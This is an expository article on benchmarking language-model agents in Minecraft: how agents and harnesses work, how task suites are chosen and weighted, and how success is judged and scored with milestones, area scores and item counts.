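# Comparing language-model agents in Minecraft: tasks, budgets, worlds, repeated runs and baselines

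## How Minecraft works as a test, and how language models play it

Minecraft is a video game in which a player moves through a landscape of cubes, breaks some of them and makes things from the pieces. Mojang Studios released the finished version in 2011, and it is the best-selling video game, with more than 425 million copies sold. AI researchers have used it as a test since the mid-2010s, at first for programs that learn by trial and error and more recently for language models. A language model only produces text, so it needs a program that gives it facts about the game and carries out its decisions. This program is called the *harness*, and it consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools and the loop that ties them together. The model and the harness together are called an *agent*.

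Researchers who compare two agents want to know which plays better, but Minecraft has no official measure of playing well.

### From bare hands to the dragon

Most research on agents uses survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing and has to stay alive. The character has a health bar and a hunger bar. Monsters appear at night and in dark places such as caves. A character that loses all its health drops everything it was carrying and reappears at the last bed it slept in or, if it hasn't slept in one, at its *spawn point*, the place where it first entered the world. Dropped items vanish after five minutes, so a player who dies far from home can lose things that took hours to gather.

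Players progress by making tools from materials according to fixed recipes, and each better tool lets them harvest materials that the last one could not. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists ten tasks leading to a first diamond: mine three wood logs, craft a crafting table (the workbench that most recipes need), craft a wooden pickaxe, mine eleven cobblestones, craft a stone pickaxe, craft a furnace, mine three iron ore, smelt the ore, craft an iron pickaxe, mine one diamond. The quantities follow from the recipes. A stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones, a furnace takes eight, and an iron pickaxe takes three iron bars.

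The game's rules require this order. Iron ore drops nothing when mined with a wooden pickaxe, according to Fandom's *Iron ore* page, and diamond ore drops nothing when mined with a stone one. But the ten tasks leave out much of what makes the route hard, such as getting food and furnace fuel and, above all, searching for materials. Trees are easy to see, but iron is mostly underground and diamond is rare and deep, so a player who knows every recipe can still dig for a long time in the wrong place.

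Many experiments stop at the diamond, but the game continues well beyond it. With a diamond pickaxe, a player can mine obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets lava. Lighting a frame of obsidian opens a portal to the Nether, an underworld full of lava, where the player has to find a fortress and kill fire creatures called blazes for their rods. The player combines powder from the rods with pearls dropped by monsters called Endermen to make Eyes of Ender. When thrown, an eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, a buried structure that contains a second portal. This portal opens when its frame holds twelve eyes, and it leads to the End, where the Ender Dragon lives. Crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon, so the player normally has to destroy the crystals before killing it.

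*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which describes the first defeat of the dragon by AI agents, counts thirteen steps from bare hands to the dragon. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a shorter route, which ends when the player activates the portal to the End, into 22 steps. The researchers chose these divisions themselves, and both are sensible.

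### Score, end point and map

Minecraft is a sandbox game with no single goal, as Mojang explains on the official site. This is much of its appeal for players, but it makes their performance harder to evaluate. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and an arcade game shows a score, so evaluators can compare players without first deciding what to measure.

Minecraft awards experience points and keeps a list of optional achievements. Experience is a poor measure of progress, though, because players gain it by killing monsters, mining, smelting, cooking and breeding animals, and a player who runs a cattle farm can gain more than one who is working toward the dragon.

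The game also has no fixed end. Killing the dragon rolls the credits, but the player then returns to the world and can keep playing indefinitely, and players who never look for the dragon face no penalty. The experimenter therefore has to decide when to stop a *run*, meaning one attempt by one agent in one world. That choice can affect the result, since an agent with no diamond after one hour might have had one after two.

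Minecraft also has no standard map. The game generates each world as players explore it, starting from a number called the *seed*, which it picks at random unless someone enters one. The seed affects whether a player starts in a forest or a desert, and so what they should do first. Wang and colleagues point out that a player in a desert should learn to harvest sand and cactus before going after iron. An agent tested in an easy world can therefore look better than one tested in a hard world.

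Seeds also offer a partial remedy, since the same seed generates the same terrain every time, as the Minecraft Wiki's *Seed (level generation)* page explains. An experimenter who publishes a seed lets others rebuild the starting world, but only if they use the same version of the game, so the version number needs to be published too. In *World spawn is located elsewhere than previously*, an entry in Mojang's bug tracker, a player reported that one seed gave different spawn points in version 1.12.2 and in a later test version. Mojang closed the entry as working as intended. The locations of structures also differ between the game's two editions, Java and Bedrock. Faldor and colleagues played on Java version 1.20.4 and Yi and colleagues on 1.21.1, although the two studies were published within weeks of each other.

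According to the Minecraft Wiki, Minecraft updates its world in steps called *ticks*, normally 20 per second, and a full day and night takes 24,000 ticks, or 20 minutes. An hour of play is thus 72,000 ticks and contains three nights. Many processes run at a speed players can't change. For example, the smelting routine in Voyager waits 240 ticks, or 12 seconds, for each piece of iron. On an ordinary server, the ticks continue while a model composes its next move, so a slow model can face nightfall and monsters after far fewer moves than a fast one.

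### Two ways to play

The *interface* is the channel through which an agent receives facts about the game and acts in it. Researchers use two main kinds.

Some agents play as people do, from images of the screen, with a simulated keyboard and mouse. To collect a block of iron ore, such an agent has to recognise it on the screen, turn until the crosshair rests on it, hold down the mouse button until the block breaks, and walk over the piece that drops. Video PreTraining, a 2022 system, learned to play this way from online videos of people playing, well enough to craft diamond tools. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays many three-dimensional games the same way. Other systems, such as JARVIS-1, add a language model as a planner. The model decides what to do next, and a separate controller, trained on gameplay, turns the decision into movements.

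The other kind of agent writes short programs instead of using the keyboard, and *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library, runs them on a character in the game. A program can read the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and can make the character walk to a point, dig or place a block, craft an item, or attack. The model receives text in return, such as a list of what the character now holds or an error message. Faldor and colleagues stress that the library contains no knowledge of how to play, and that the model still chooses what to do and in what order.

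This second arrangement is far more convenient for a language model, because reading text and writing code are what it does best. It also removes the need for hand-eye coordination, and perhaps some of the need to look around. Yi and colleagues show that the usual Mineflayer routines pick their targets from all of the map loaded around the character, including ore behind solid rock. Wang and colleagues declined to compare their own program-writing agent directly with agents that work from screen images, on the grounds that the two face different problems. That seems right to me, since only the agents that work from images have to solve perception and fine motor control.

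Agents with the same kind of interface can differ greatly in how much of the playing is done by code that people wrote beforehand. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin, with no helper routines added. Wang and colleagues added routines, including one that finds, mines and picks up a given number of blocks and one that fights a named monster and collects what it drops. *ODYSSEY*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, provided the most, with 40 basic skills and 183 larger ones built from them. One of the larger skills, mineDiamond, first runs another skill to craft an iron pickaxe if the character has none, and that skill likewise runs others to get what it needs. A model with that library can reach a diamond by making one correct choice, while a model with only Mineflayer has to work out all the steps and write the code for them, so success in the two cases is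 not evidence of the same ability.

### One turn of a program-writing agent

Researchers at NVIDIA and four American universities built Voyager in 2023, and many later researchers have copied it or compared their own agents with it. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 for minor jobs. Nobody trained either model for the game. Voyager stores everything it learns as text and code outside the model.

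A turn starts with choosing a task, a step Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 receives a prompt that sets a standing aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and describes the character's situation: what it holds and wears, which blocks and creatures are within 32 blocks, the type of landscape, the time of day, health, hunger and position. The prompt also lists the tasks Voyager has completed and failed. GPT-4 reasons briefly and proposes one task in a fixed form, such as mining a certain number of a certain block. The instructions ask for something new but not too hard, and they rule out building and planting because Voyager cannot see the screen to check the result.

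The curriculum prompt leaves out nearby creatures for the first five tasks and the agent's health and hunger for the first fifteen. Wang and colleagues introduced this schedule so that the agent begins with simple tasks and moves on to varied ones.

Before writing code for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, Voyager searches its *skill library*, a store of programs that worked on earlier tasks. Each program has a short description in plain English, which Voyager converts into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It also embeds a rough suggestion from GPT-3.5 about how to approach the new task, then retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have embeddings closest to the suggestion's.

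GPT-4 then gets a second prompt with the task, the five programs, the ready-made routines and the character's situation. It has to explain what went wrong in the previous attempt, if there was one, then make a plan and write a JavaScript function. The prompt asks for a general function that later programs can reuse and that checks what the character has instead of assuming it.

Mineflayer runs the function in the game, which produces two kinds of feedback. The first is a log of messages from the routines. In Wang and colleagues' shovel example, the log shows that the character cannot make a shovel because it lacks two sticks, and cannot make sticks because it lacks two planks. In the next version of the program, GPT-4 adds lines that count the planks and fetch wood if there are too few. The second is an error from the JavaScript interpreter. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, the interpreter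 returned an error because no such item exists. GPT-4 then switched to a wooden axe, which the character can make from acacia planks.

After each attempt, Voyager checks whether it has completed the task. A separate call to GPT-4, prompted to act as a critic, receives the task and the character's state, decides whether the task is done, and gives advice if it isn't. For example, two oak logs and two spruce logs satisfy a task to mine three logs. For a task to kill a zombie, one of the worked examples in the prompt accepts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof, since zombies drop it. Using a critic spares the researchers from writing a separate test for every task the curriculum might invent. However, Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof of beating a spider, and rotten flesh from an earlier fight could lead it to pass a task the character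 had not completed. Voyager uses the check to decide when to move on, but experimenters need a separate measure to establish what happened.

If the critic approves, Voyager adds the program to the skill library and the curriculum chooses a new task. If not, GPT-4 tries again with the log, the errors and the advice in its prompt. After four rounds in total, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, though the curriculum may propose it again later. Wang and colleagues measure the length of their experiments in these rounds, or *prompting iterations*. Each iteration consists of one request to the model for a program and the return of the result, and it takes at least two calls to GPT-4, one for the program and one for the check.

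Voyager's harness also makes the rules more lenient. A character that dies respawns nearby with its inventory, which it would drop under the normal rules.

More recent models need less scaffolding. Like Voyager, the agents of Faldor and colleagues repeatedly write a program, run it and read the output, but they have no separate curriculum or critic. They received a one-paragraph objective and general advice to verify results, build reusable tools and keep notes, and they decided for themselves which tools to build and what notes to keep. Most of their learning strategy therefore comes from the model, whereas much of Voyager's is built into the harness. A comparison between the two would have to account for this difference, since a better result could come from either the model or the harness.

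### What a comparison has to settle

Since the game supplies no score, end point or map, and the harness can do anything from almost nothing to most of the work, an experimenter has to settle the following before the first run:

1. the *task suite*, the fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts;
2. what counts as success, who or what checks it, and whether an agent gets credit for *milestones*, checkable steps on the way to a distant goal, such as holding an iron pickaxe;
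3. access, meaning what the agents may know about the world, which actions and ready-made skills they have, and whether the normal rules on death apply;
4. the *budget* at which a run stops, in game time, real time, model calls, tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) or money;
5. the worlds, with their seeds, the version of the game and the difficulty setting;
6. the number of runs that each agent gets in each world;
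7. the *baselines*, the other agents, people or simple programs against which the new agent has to prove itself.

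## Choosing the tasks

The task suite comes first because the other decisions depend on it. The time budget, for example, has to suit the task, since ten minutes is plenty for crafting a wooden sword but far too little for killing the Ender Dragon. Researchers have used five main kinds of task, often several in one suite.

### Five kinds of task

The simplest design sets one distant goal, such as getting a diamond or killing the Ender Dragon, and counts the runs that reach it. Such a goal requires a full range of abilities, from finding food to planning hours ahead, and anyone who knows the game understands the result. But each run counts only as a success or a failure, so an agent that dies on its first night gets the same zero as one that ends a single Eye of Ender short of opening the portal. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) included the dragon in *MineDojo* as a long-term goal, and thought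 a regular human player might need many days to kill it. That task could not have distinguished between the agents of the time, since all of them would have failed.

Changing the harness can also make a distant goal quick to reach. Liu and colleagues' scripted skills obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs.

Scoring a task by a sequence of milestones gives credit for partial progress. Yi and colleagues score their 22-step route this way, and they don't tell the agent how long its budget is or how many points each step earns. An agent that knew both could spend its last minutes collecting easy points instead of working toward the portal.

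The steps are unevenly spaced, though. In the scripted runs of Liu and colleagues, a stone tool took 1.5 minutes on average and a diamond 6.5. If each of Voyager's ten tasks earned one point, the first five, up to the stone pickaxe, would earn half the points in less than a quarter of the time it takes to get a diamond. Ladders are also built around a particular route, so a player who finds an iron pickaxe in a village chest skips several milestones without doing anything wrong.

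Other researchers count how many different types of item an agent obtains, which suits an explorer such as Voyager. The count shows breadth and initiative, and even a strong agent is unlikely to reach the maximum soon. But item types differ enormously in difficulty. A player with a stack of planks can make stairs, slabs, doors, fences, signs and buttons at a crafting table and gain six types, while a diamond counts as one. The count may also reflect the harness more than the model. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can collect any of more than 790 types of item, along with its prerequisites, once the model names it.

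Many short tasks, such as shearing a sheep or crafting a ladder, give an experimenter many measurements for little money and show where an agent is weak. They don't test abilities that only become apparent over hours of play, such as remembering where the village was, surviving several nights, or deciding what to do next when nobody has set a task. An agent that does well on short tasks could therefore still wander aimlessly in a long run.

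The last kind of task is free-form, such as building a haunted house. Building is a large part of why people play Minecraft, and it requires spatial planning that crafting a pickaxe does not. The results are hard to judge, so *MineCEraft* (2026) sets construction tasks and grades the finished structures by fixed rules. This makes the grades repeatable, but they ignore any quality the rules don't cover.

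### Where the tasks come from

Almost every later suite borrows from MineDojo or is designed to differ from it. The MineDojo documentation lists 1,581 programmatic tasks, 1,560 creative tasks and the task of defeating the Ender Dragon. In a programmatic task, a program can determine success from the state of the game. Each programmatic task has a goal in English, starting conditions and a test for success. Some also have written hints, and a few have a finer-grained reward.

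Fan and colleagues generated these tasks from templates in four categories: survival, harvesting, making progressively better tools, and combat. For harvesting and combat, they combined each target with the possible starting inventories and world conditions. For example, in the easy wool task the agent starts with shears and a sheep nearby, while in the hard one it has to make the shears and find a sheep. They then removed impossible combinations, such as farming certain plants in a desert.

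The researchers wrote 216 of the creative tasks themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 by giving examples to OpenAI's GPT-3. For the YouTube tasks, a human annotator accepted or rejected each video by its title, then watched the accepted ones and edited their descriptions into goals. The researchers also picked 64 core tasks for newcomers, judging half of them "standard" and half "difficult". Their own experiments covered 12 tasks, including milking a cow, fighting a zombie and digging a hole, so the size of a suite is a poor guide to how many of its tasks anyone has run.

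In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 3,452 *atomic tasks* in 11 categories and 41 subcategories. They filtered tasks from MineDojo and other earlier work, took more from the Minecraft Wiki, and brainstormed others with language models and a university Minecraft club. They also generated tasks from the game's data, such as crafting each item the game marks as craftable. People and scripts then checked the list.

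An atomic task consists only of a goal, such as mining stone. The experimenter sets the starting conditions separately, such as whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe or whether it is raining, using commands written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Atomic tasks can be combined with "and" (find a melon and mine a lodestone) or "or" (craft a wooden sword or find a diamond). This gives an almost unlimited supply of tasks, but random pairs rarely resemble anything a player would want to do, and a task joined by "or" is only as hard as its easiest part.

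Zheng and colleagues ran four agents that play from screen images on 35 tasks. A vision-language model scored their progress from 0 to 1. GROOT, which imitates a reference video, led in mining with 0.67. STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, led in crafting with 0.57. The basic version of Video PreTraining came narrowly first in finding places, with 0.75, and last in crafting, with 0.41. GROOT would have ranked first in a suite made up mostly of mining tasks, and STEVE-1 in one made up mostly of crafting tasks.

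Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the tasks in *MineNPC-Task* from play instead of inventing them. Eight experienced players worked alongside a GPT-4o agent and asked it for things they wanted, such as 20 oak logs or a pickaxe from a storage place they had earlier told it to remember. The researchers turned these requests into templates that state what each step depends on, which details it needs and what counts as success. A simple program then judged completion from evidence in the game.

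The suite is small, with 44 tasks divided into 216 subtasks, and the agent failed 71 of the subtasks (33%). It exposed failures that templated tasks would probably have missed, including six that arose when players used phrases like "the block I'm looking at". The researchers acknowledge possible selection bias. Each session also began with guided demonstrations of what the agent could do, such as recalling landmarks and fetching things, which may have influenced what the players asked for. Still, of the suites described here, this one probably best represents what people want from a Minecraft companion.

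Liu and colleagues designed their suite around their own library, so that no single skill would solve a task. It has three types:

- In *long-term planning*, the agent plans which weapons and armour to make, then fights one or more monsters. The researchers record success, remaining health and time. Cooking and animal husbandry also appear here.
- In *dynamic-immediate planning*, the agent does farm work such as milking a cow or making sugar, and has to react to what is nearby. The measures are success and time.
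- In *autonomous exploration*, the agent chooses its own goals. The researchers count distinct items, items crafted, recipes and advancements (the game's optional achievements) unlocked, and distance travelled.

The division is useful because it separates planning before acting from adjusting along the way. The distance measure is the weakest part, since an agent that walks in a straight line for an hour does well on it.

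### How a suite can mislead

The most common fault is that the people who built the agent also wrote the test. Liu and colleagues did this. Li and colleagues wrote their own harder tasks, including the dragon, because they thought the existing basic ones too limited. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) introduces both a new agent and LongBench, a set of 14 tasks for evaluating it. This doesn't imply bad faith, since people who have improved an agent's memory will naturally write tasks that need memory. But if the agent wins on those tasks, the result shows only that it does well at what its builders thought important.

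Zheng and colleagues complained in 2025 that each Minecraft agent had its own set of tasks, and proposed a fixed set of 100 as a common standard. *HiSTEVE 1.0* and *MineNPC-Task*, both from 2026, still came with their own tasks. A sensible compromise is to report results on both one's own tasks and a suite that somebody else designed.

Choosing tasks after seeing results is worse. Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, each try 40 tasks once. Both complete 10, neither completes another 10, and each completes 10 that the other doesn't, so each scores 20 of 40, or 50%. A's builders then drop five tasks as unrepresentative, and all five happen to be ones that only B completed. A now has 20 of 35, or 57%, and B has 15 of 35, or 43%. A reader of the final table cannot tell that any tasks were dropped.

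The best protection against a biased choice of tasks is to publish the list before the first run or draw the tasks at random from a large pool. Zheng and colleagues used hand-picked tasks for their main results, but also ran three of the agents on 90 atomic tasks drawn at random and 60 combinations. If a task turns out to be broken, somebody who doesn't know which agent it hurt should decide whether to remove it.

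Near-duplicate tasks skew scores in a way that is harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues found that MineDojo lists "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal" as separate creative tasks, so an agent that can build a portal gets credit twice. Generating tasks from templates can make the problem worse. If a suite contains thirty variations on killing a sheep and two on finding a village, the average mostly measures how well an agent kills sheep.

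Impossible tasks lower every agent's score and hide how close the best agents are to the highest achievable score. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks can't be done. An agent that completes 72 of the remaining 80 scores 72%, though it completed 90% of the possible tasks, and every gap between agents shrinks by a fifth. Some tasks are clearly impossible, such as mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe, but others are debatable. Zheng and colleagues list a working calculator made of redstone, the game's wiring material, among MineDojo's unsolvable tasks, but dedicated players have built such calculators. A life-sized replica of "your house" is clearly impossible, since a language model has no house. To check a suite, an experimenter should have a competent person complete each task under the agents' conditions and within their budget.

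Starting equipment can remove the hard part of a task without changing its name. In MCU, "mine diamonds" can mean that the agent starts with an iron pickaxe and with diamond ore close by, to test mining separately from preparation. This is a reasonable test, but the agent skips the first nine of Voyager's ten tasks and the search for the ore, so passing does not show that it could get a diamond from nothing. By contrast, *HiSTEVE 1.0* starts 11 of LongBench's 14 tasks with an empty inventory. A report should print the starting inventory and surroundings next to each task's name.

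A task's difficulty depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on its inventory. Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT on sleeping in a bed. When the bed was right in front of the agent on an open plain, GROOT's progress score was 0.85. When the agent and bed were inside a house, the score fell to 0.50, and in some runs the agent opened a chest or walked out of the door. Over six tasks, GROOT's average score was 0.50 on the simple versions and 0.36 on the hard ones. Testing each task in only one setup can therefore badly overstate how well an agent has learned it.

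### What the model already knows

A language model learns about Minecraft from its training data before it starts to play. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, a paper from January 2023, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on the recipes of 391 items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of them and gave the exact recipe, including quantities, for 55%. For the 37 items in the tool progression, the figures were 81% and 69%. Most experiments use these items, and today's models very likely know them better than Codex did.

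Whether an agent's prior knowledge of Minecraft is a fault in the comparison depends on the question. If the aim is to find the agent that plays best, knowledge of the game is part of playing well. Liu and colleagues deliberately added to it by training a model on more than 390,000 questions and answers derived from the Minecraft Wiki. The trained model succeeded at killing a single zombie in 8 of 8 runs, compared with 4 of 8 for the original. But if the aim is to measure how well an agent explores and infers in an unfamiliar place, such a result doesn't show whether the agent worked something out or remembered it.

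One way to reduce the effect of a model's prior knowledge is to change the game's rules. *ADAM* (2024) reports that altered crafting recipes left even the best-informed models without useful prior knowledge. An experimenter can therefore compare the same agent under familiar and unfamiliar recipes and attribute the difference in performance to memory. Other prior knowledge remains, such as that iron is found underground and that monsters appear at night, and the altered game is no longer the one people play.

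The other remedy is to leave out the tasks that need the knowledge. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 3,382 tasks from MCU's pool. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each task along with a reference sheet of Minecraft rules, and had it identify tasks that depend on rules far from ordinary common sense, as many crafting recipes do. They kept the remaining 1,497, or 44%. The filter makes the benchmark a better test of exploration but a poorer test of Minecraft, because most of the steps toward defeating the dragon depend on arbitrary recipes.

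### From one step to four

Ju and colleagues then combined the remaining tasks into chains of up to four steps. Each instruction states the final goal but leaves out some prerequisites, such as making the right tool, so the agent has to notice what is missing. Several language-model agents worked together to create each task by choosing the steps, building a scene in the game and writing a check for each step. Human reviewers rejected 226 of the 1,039 resulting tasks, which left 813.

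Each run lasted three minutes, and the agent saw the game as images. The table gives task completion rates for five of the 18 models.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

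Across all multi-step tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 77.7% to 23.9%. Six of the 18 models completed no four-step tasks. Lack of time is an unlikely cause, because Opus 4.6 averaged about 11 seconds of the three minutes allowed on the multi-step tasks it completed.

The milestones help explain the fall. Opus 4.6 reached 57% of them in two-step tasks, 55% in three-step tasks and 53% in four-step tasks. If steps succeeded independently at those rates, the model would complete about 32%, 17% and 8% of the tasks. Its actual completion rates are almost the same for two-step tasks and a little higher for the longer ones. So the biggest change comes with the first hidden step, when the success rate on a single step drops from 78% to below 60%. After that, longer chains are harder mainly because there are more chances to fail. Neither effect can be measured with one-step tasks alone.

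Agents can also rank differently by milestones reached than by tasks completed. GPT-5.4 reached more of the milestones than GPT-5.2 (42.9% against 41.6%) but completed fewer of the tasks (18.1% against 21.3%).

The design calls for caution because Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, also helped to generate the tasks and filtered the pool. Reviewers judged each task while watching a recording of Opus 4.6 attempting it. Ju and colleagues argue that rule-based checks and human review limit any bias, which is plausible. A model outside the comparison would still have been a better choice, because reviewers may think a task is broken when the agent in the recording simply failed at it.

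### Weighting the tasks

When a suite contains tasks of different difficulty, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Most reports take a plain average over all tasks, so the weight of each kind of task depends on how many of that kind the suite includes. In the following invented example, a suite has 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones.

| | 50 easy tasks | 10 hard tasks | Average over all 60 tasks | Average of the two groups |
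|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 10% | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Agent B | 85% | 40% | 77.5% | 62.5% |

In the plain average, A completes the equivalent of 47.5 easy tasks and 1 hard one, or 48.5 of 60. B completes 42.5 easy tasks and 4 hard ones, or 46.5 of 60, and trails by more than three percentage points. If the two groups count equally, the same results put B ahead by ten points. B's advantage on hard tasks (30 points) is three times A's advantage on easy ones (10 points), so B leads whenever the hard tasks carry more than a quarter of the weight, and in the plain average they carry a sixth.

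Weighting also affects the results of real suites. *MineExplorer* has 260 one-step tasks and 553 longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's overall success rate is 41.1%. It would be 50.8% if the one-step and multi-step groups counted equally, and about 36% if each of the four task lengths did. The weights can also change the ranking. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro leads Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15.5% to 15.4% in the published average, but Gemini leads by 21.4% to 20.9% when the two groups count equally. The reversal comes entirely from the weights, though gaps this small may well be due to chance.

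The right weighting depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a companion for ordinary players could weight tasks by how often players ask for them. A collection like that of Mohan Doss and colleagues would help, though 44 tasks from eight people are too few to estimate frequencies well. Someone who wants to know which agent is closer to finishing the game should give most of the weight to long tasks. For almost any purpose, it makes sense to average near-duplicates first, so that thirty sheep hunts count as one task. The experimenter should fix the weights before the first run and publish the results for each group of tasks, so that readers with a different purpose can apply their own weights.

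## Deciding what counts as success

After choosing and weighting the tasks, an experimenter needs a way to tell whether an agent completed them. Researchers have used five kinds of judge: a program that reads the game state, the agent itself, another model that watches a recording, people who watch recordings, and an opponent in a match. The choice depends mostly on the task, because a program that can count diamonds can't assess whether a house looks haunted.

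### Programs that read the game

A program is the best way to score any task that leaves a definite trace in the game. It takes almost no resources to run, applies the same test to every agent and gives the same result each time. Yi and colleagues wrote a scorer that samples the true state of the world every 20 ticks and again whenever the agent finishes an action. The agent cannot access this channel, so it can affect its score only by playing. An item milestone counts if the item is in the inventory, in either hand or among the armour. For a Nether portal, the program checks for a complete frame near the character, and for a fortress it checks whether the character is inside.

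Repeated sampling matters because a single check at the end of a run would give no credit to an agent that found a diamond and then fell into lava with it. Under Yi and colleagues' rules, a milestone still counts if the agent later loses or uses up the item.

The test also has to match the wording of the task. If the task is to mine 16 stones, an inventory with 16 stones proves little, since the agent may have started with them or taken them from a chest. Comparing the inventory before and after rules out stones the agent started with, and Minecraft's count of the blocks each player has mined rules out stones taken from a chest.

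The validators that Mohan Doss and colleagues used to judge their eight players' requests make before-and-after comparisons of this kind. They look at changes in the character's inventory, equipment and position, at nearby blocks and creatures, and at recent chat, then return a pass or fail with a reason. The researchers call them simple and machine-checkable. But the validator's prompt describes it as an AI agent, and its report includes a confidence score from 0 to 10, so a language model appears to make at least part of the judgement. The researchers don't report comparing its verdicts with a person's.

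Their main result, 71 failures in 216 subtasks, also depends on how the requests were divided. GPT-4o, the model under test, broke the players' 44 requests into subtasks, and its planning prompt requires a success criterion for each one. Some subtasks are as small as walking to a chest. An agent that fails one step of a request has a failure rate of 20% if it split the request into five steps, but 10% if it used ten. Subtask failure rates are therefore comparable between two agents only if both work from the same list. The published list of all 216 subtasks now makes this possible.

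### The agent's own verdict

Most agents judge their own work as they play, as Voyager does with its critic. That verdict must not supply the score.

An agent's judgment of its own success is unreliable partly because the mistake that makes it fail a task often makes it misjudge the result too. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a match in which an agent wrongly concluded that there were no sweet berries to pick because its code had searched the inventory instead of the field. If that agent had used the same check to judge whether it had picked all the available berries, it would have wrongly concluded that it had.

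A second reason is that each agent has its own critic, and critics differ in strictness. Suppose agents A and B each complete 50 of 100 tasks. A's critic accepts 45 of the successes and none of the failures. B's critic accepts all 50 successes and 15 of the failures. By their own verdicts, A scores 45% and B scores 65%, though they play equally well. Also, when developers tune an agent against its own verdicts, the easiest way to raise the score is to make the critic more lenient.

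The agents' own verdicts are still worth recording next to an independent check. In the example, B reports success on 15 of the 50 tasks it failed. That is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide for itself when to stop, and it doesn't show in the score alone.

### Measuring partial progress

Yi and colleagues measure partial progress with three formulas. The first two apply to their 22 milestones on the way to the End, whose values rise from 10 points for a log to 300 for an active End portal. Let vⱼ be the value of milestone j and tⱼ the time at which the agent first reaches it. The score at time t is the highest value reached so far, or zero if the agent has reached nothing:

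S(t) = max { vⱼ : tⱼ ≤ t }

The points don't add up, so an agent that holds a diamond has 150 points however many earlier milestones it passed or skipped. The score at the end of the run shows how far the agent got, but not how quickly. The second formula takes the area under the curve of S(t) and divides it by the largest possible area, which is 300 points held for the whole length of the run, T:

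Area score = (1 / (300 × T)) × ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

The two invented runs below both last 60 minutes and end with a diamond. For simplicity, only three milestones count.

| | Stone pickaxe (70) | Iron pickaxe (130) | Diamond (150) | Final score | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | minute 6 | minute 12 | minute 30 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Run 2 | minute 12 | minute 36 | minute 54 | 150 | 0.27 |

Run 1 holds 70 points for 6 minutes, 130 for 18 and 150 for 30, which gives 420 + 2,340 + 4,500 = 7,260 point-minutes. The maximum is 300 × 60 = 18,000, so the area score is 0.40. Run 2 holds 70 points for 24 minutes, 130 for 18 and 150 for 6, which gives 4,920 point-minutes and an area score of 0.27.

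The area score rewards both speed and depth, so a middling value can come from a run that reached iron quickly and then got stuck, or from one that started slowly and went further. The area score is best reported beside the final score and the times when agents reached the main milestones.

The third formula is for open-ended collecting. If Iₖ is the set of item types the character holds at sample k, the score is the number of different types in all the samples up to time t:

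D(t) = | I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ … ∪ Iₖ |

An item counts once, the first time the scorer sees it, and still counts after the agent has used it. Yi and colleagues also average D(t) over the run, which lasts two hours of game time. When agents knew only what they had seen, Kimi K3.1 Pro ended with 136.8 item types and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash with 118.7, but their averages were almost identical, at 82.0 and 81.9. Kimi's advantage appeared late, so a shorter run might well have ended in a tie or with DeepSeek ahead.

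### Points and colours

The designers of a scale choose how many points each milestone is worth. On Yi and colleagues' scale, an agent that already has iron ingots gains 30 points for crafting a pickaxe, which takes seconds if it has the other materials. It then gains only 20 points for finding a diamond, the step where most of their agents got stuck.

Average scores on the 300-point scale make large differences in ability look small. Under the same rules on knowledge, Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 154.4 points and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 139.6, but Kimi reached the diamond in 72% of its runs and DeepSeek in 32%.

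An average can also hide differences between agents. Suppose all ten of agent A's runs end with a diamond, worth 150 points, while five of agent B's runs end with an iron pickaxe (130) and five with a diamond pickaxe (170). Both agents average 150. A would lead by ten points if the designer had valued the diamond at 160, and B would lead by ten if the designer had instead valued the diamond pickaxe at 190.

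For this reason, Yi and colleagues also report the share of runs that reach each milestone or a later one. In the example, all of A's runs reach the diamond but none reach the diamond pickaxe, while half of B's runs reach both. These shares show where each agent gets stuck, and they depend on the order of the milestones but not on their values. Counting later milestones avoids penalising an agent that skips a step, but it makes little difference in practice because only one of 600 runs counted as reaching the diamond without the agent ever holding one.

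Item counts have a similar problem, because Minecraft treats oak and birch slabs as different items, and does the same for each colour of wool. An agent can raise its count by repeating one recipe with different wood. When Yi and colleagues merged items that differed only in wood or dye, Kimi's count fell from 136.8 to 116.9 and DeepSeek's from 118.7 to 105.5. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank by more than a third, from 18.1 items to 11.4.

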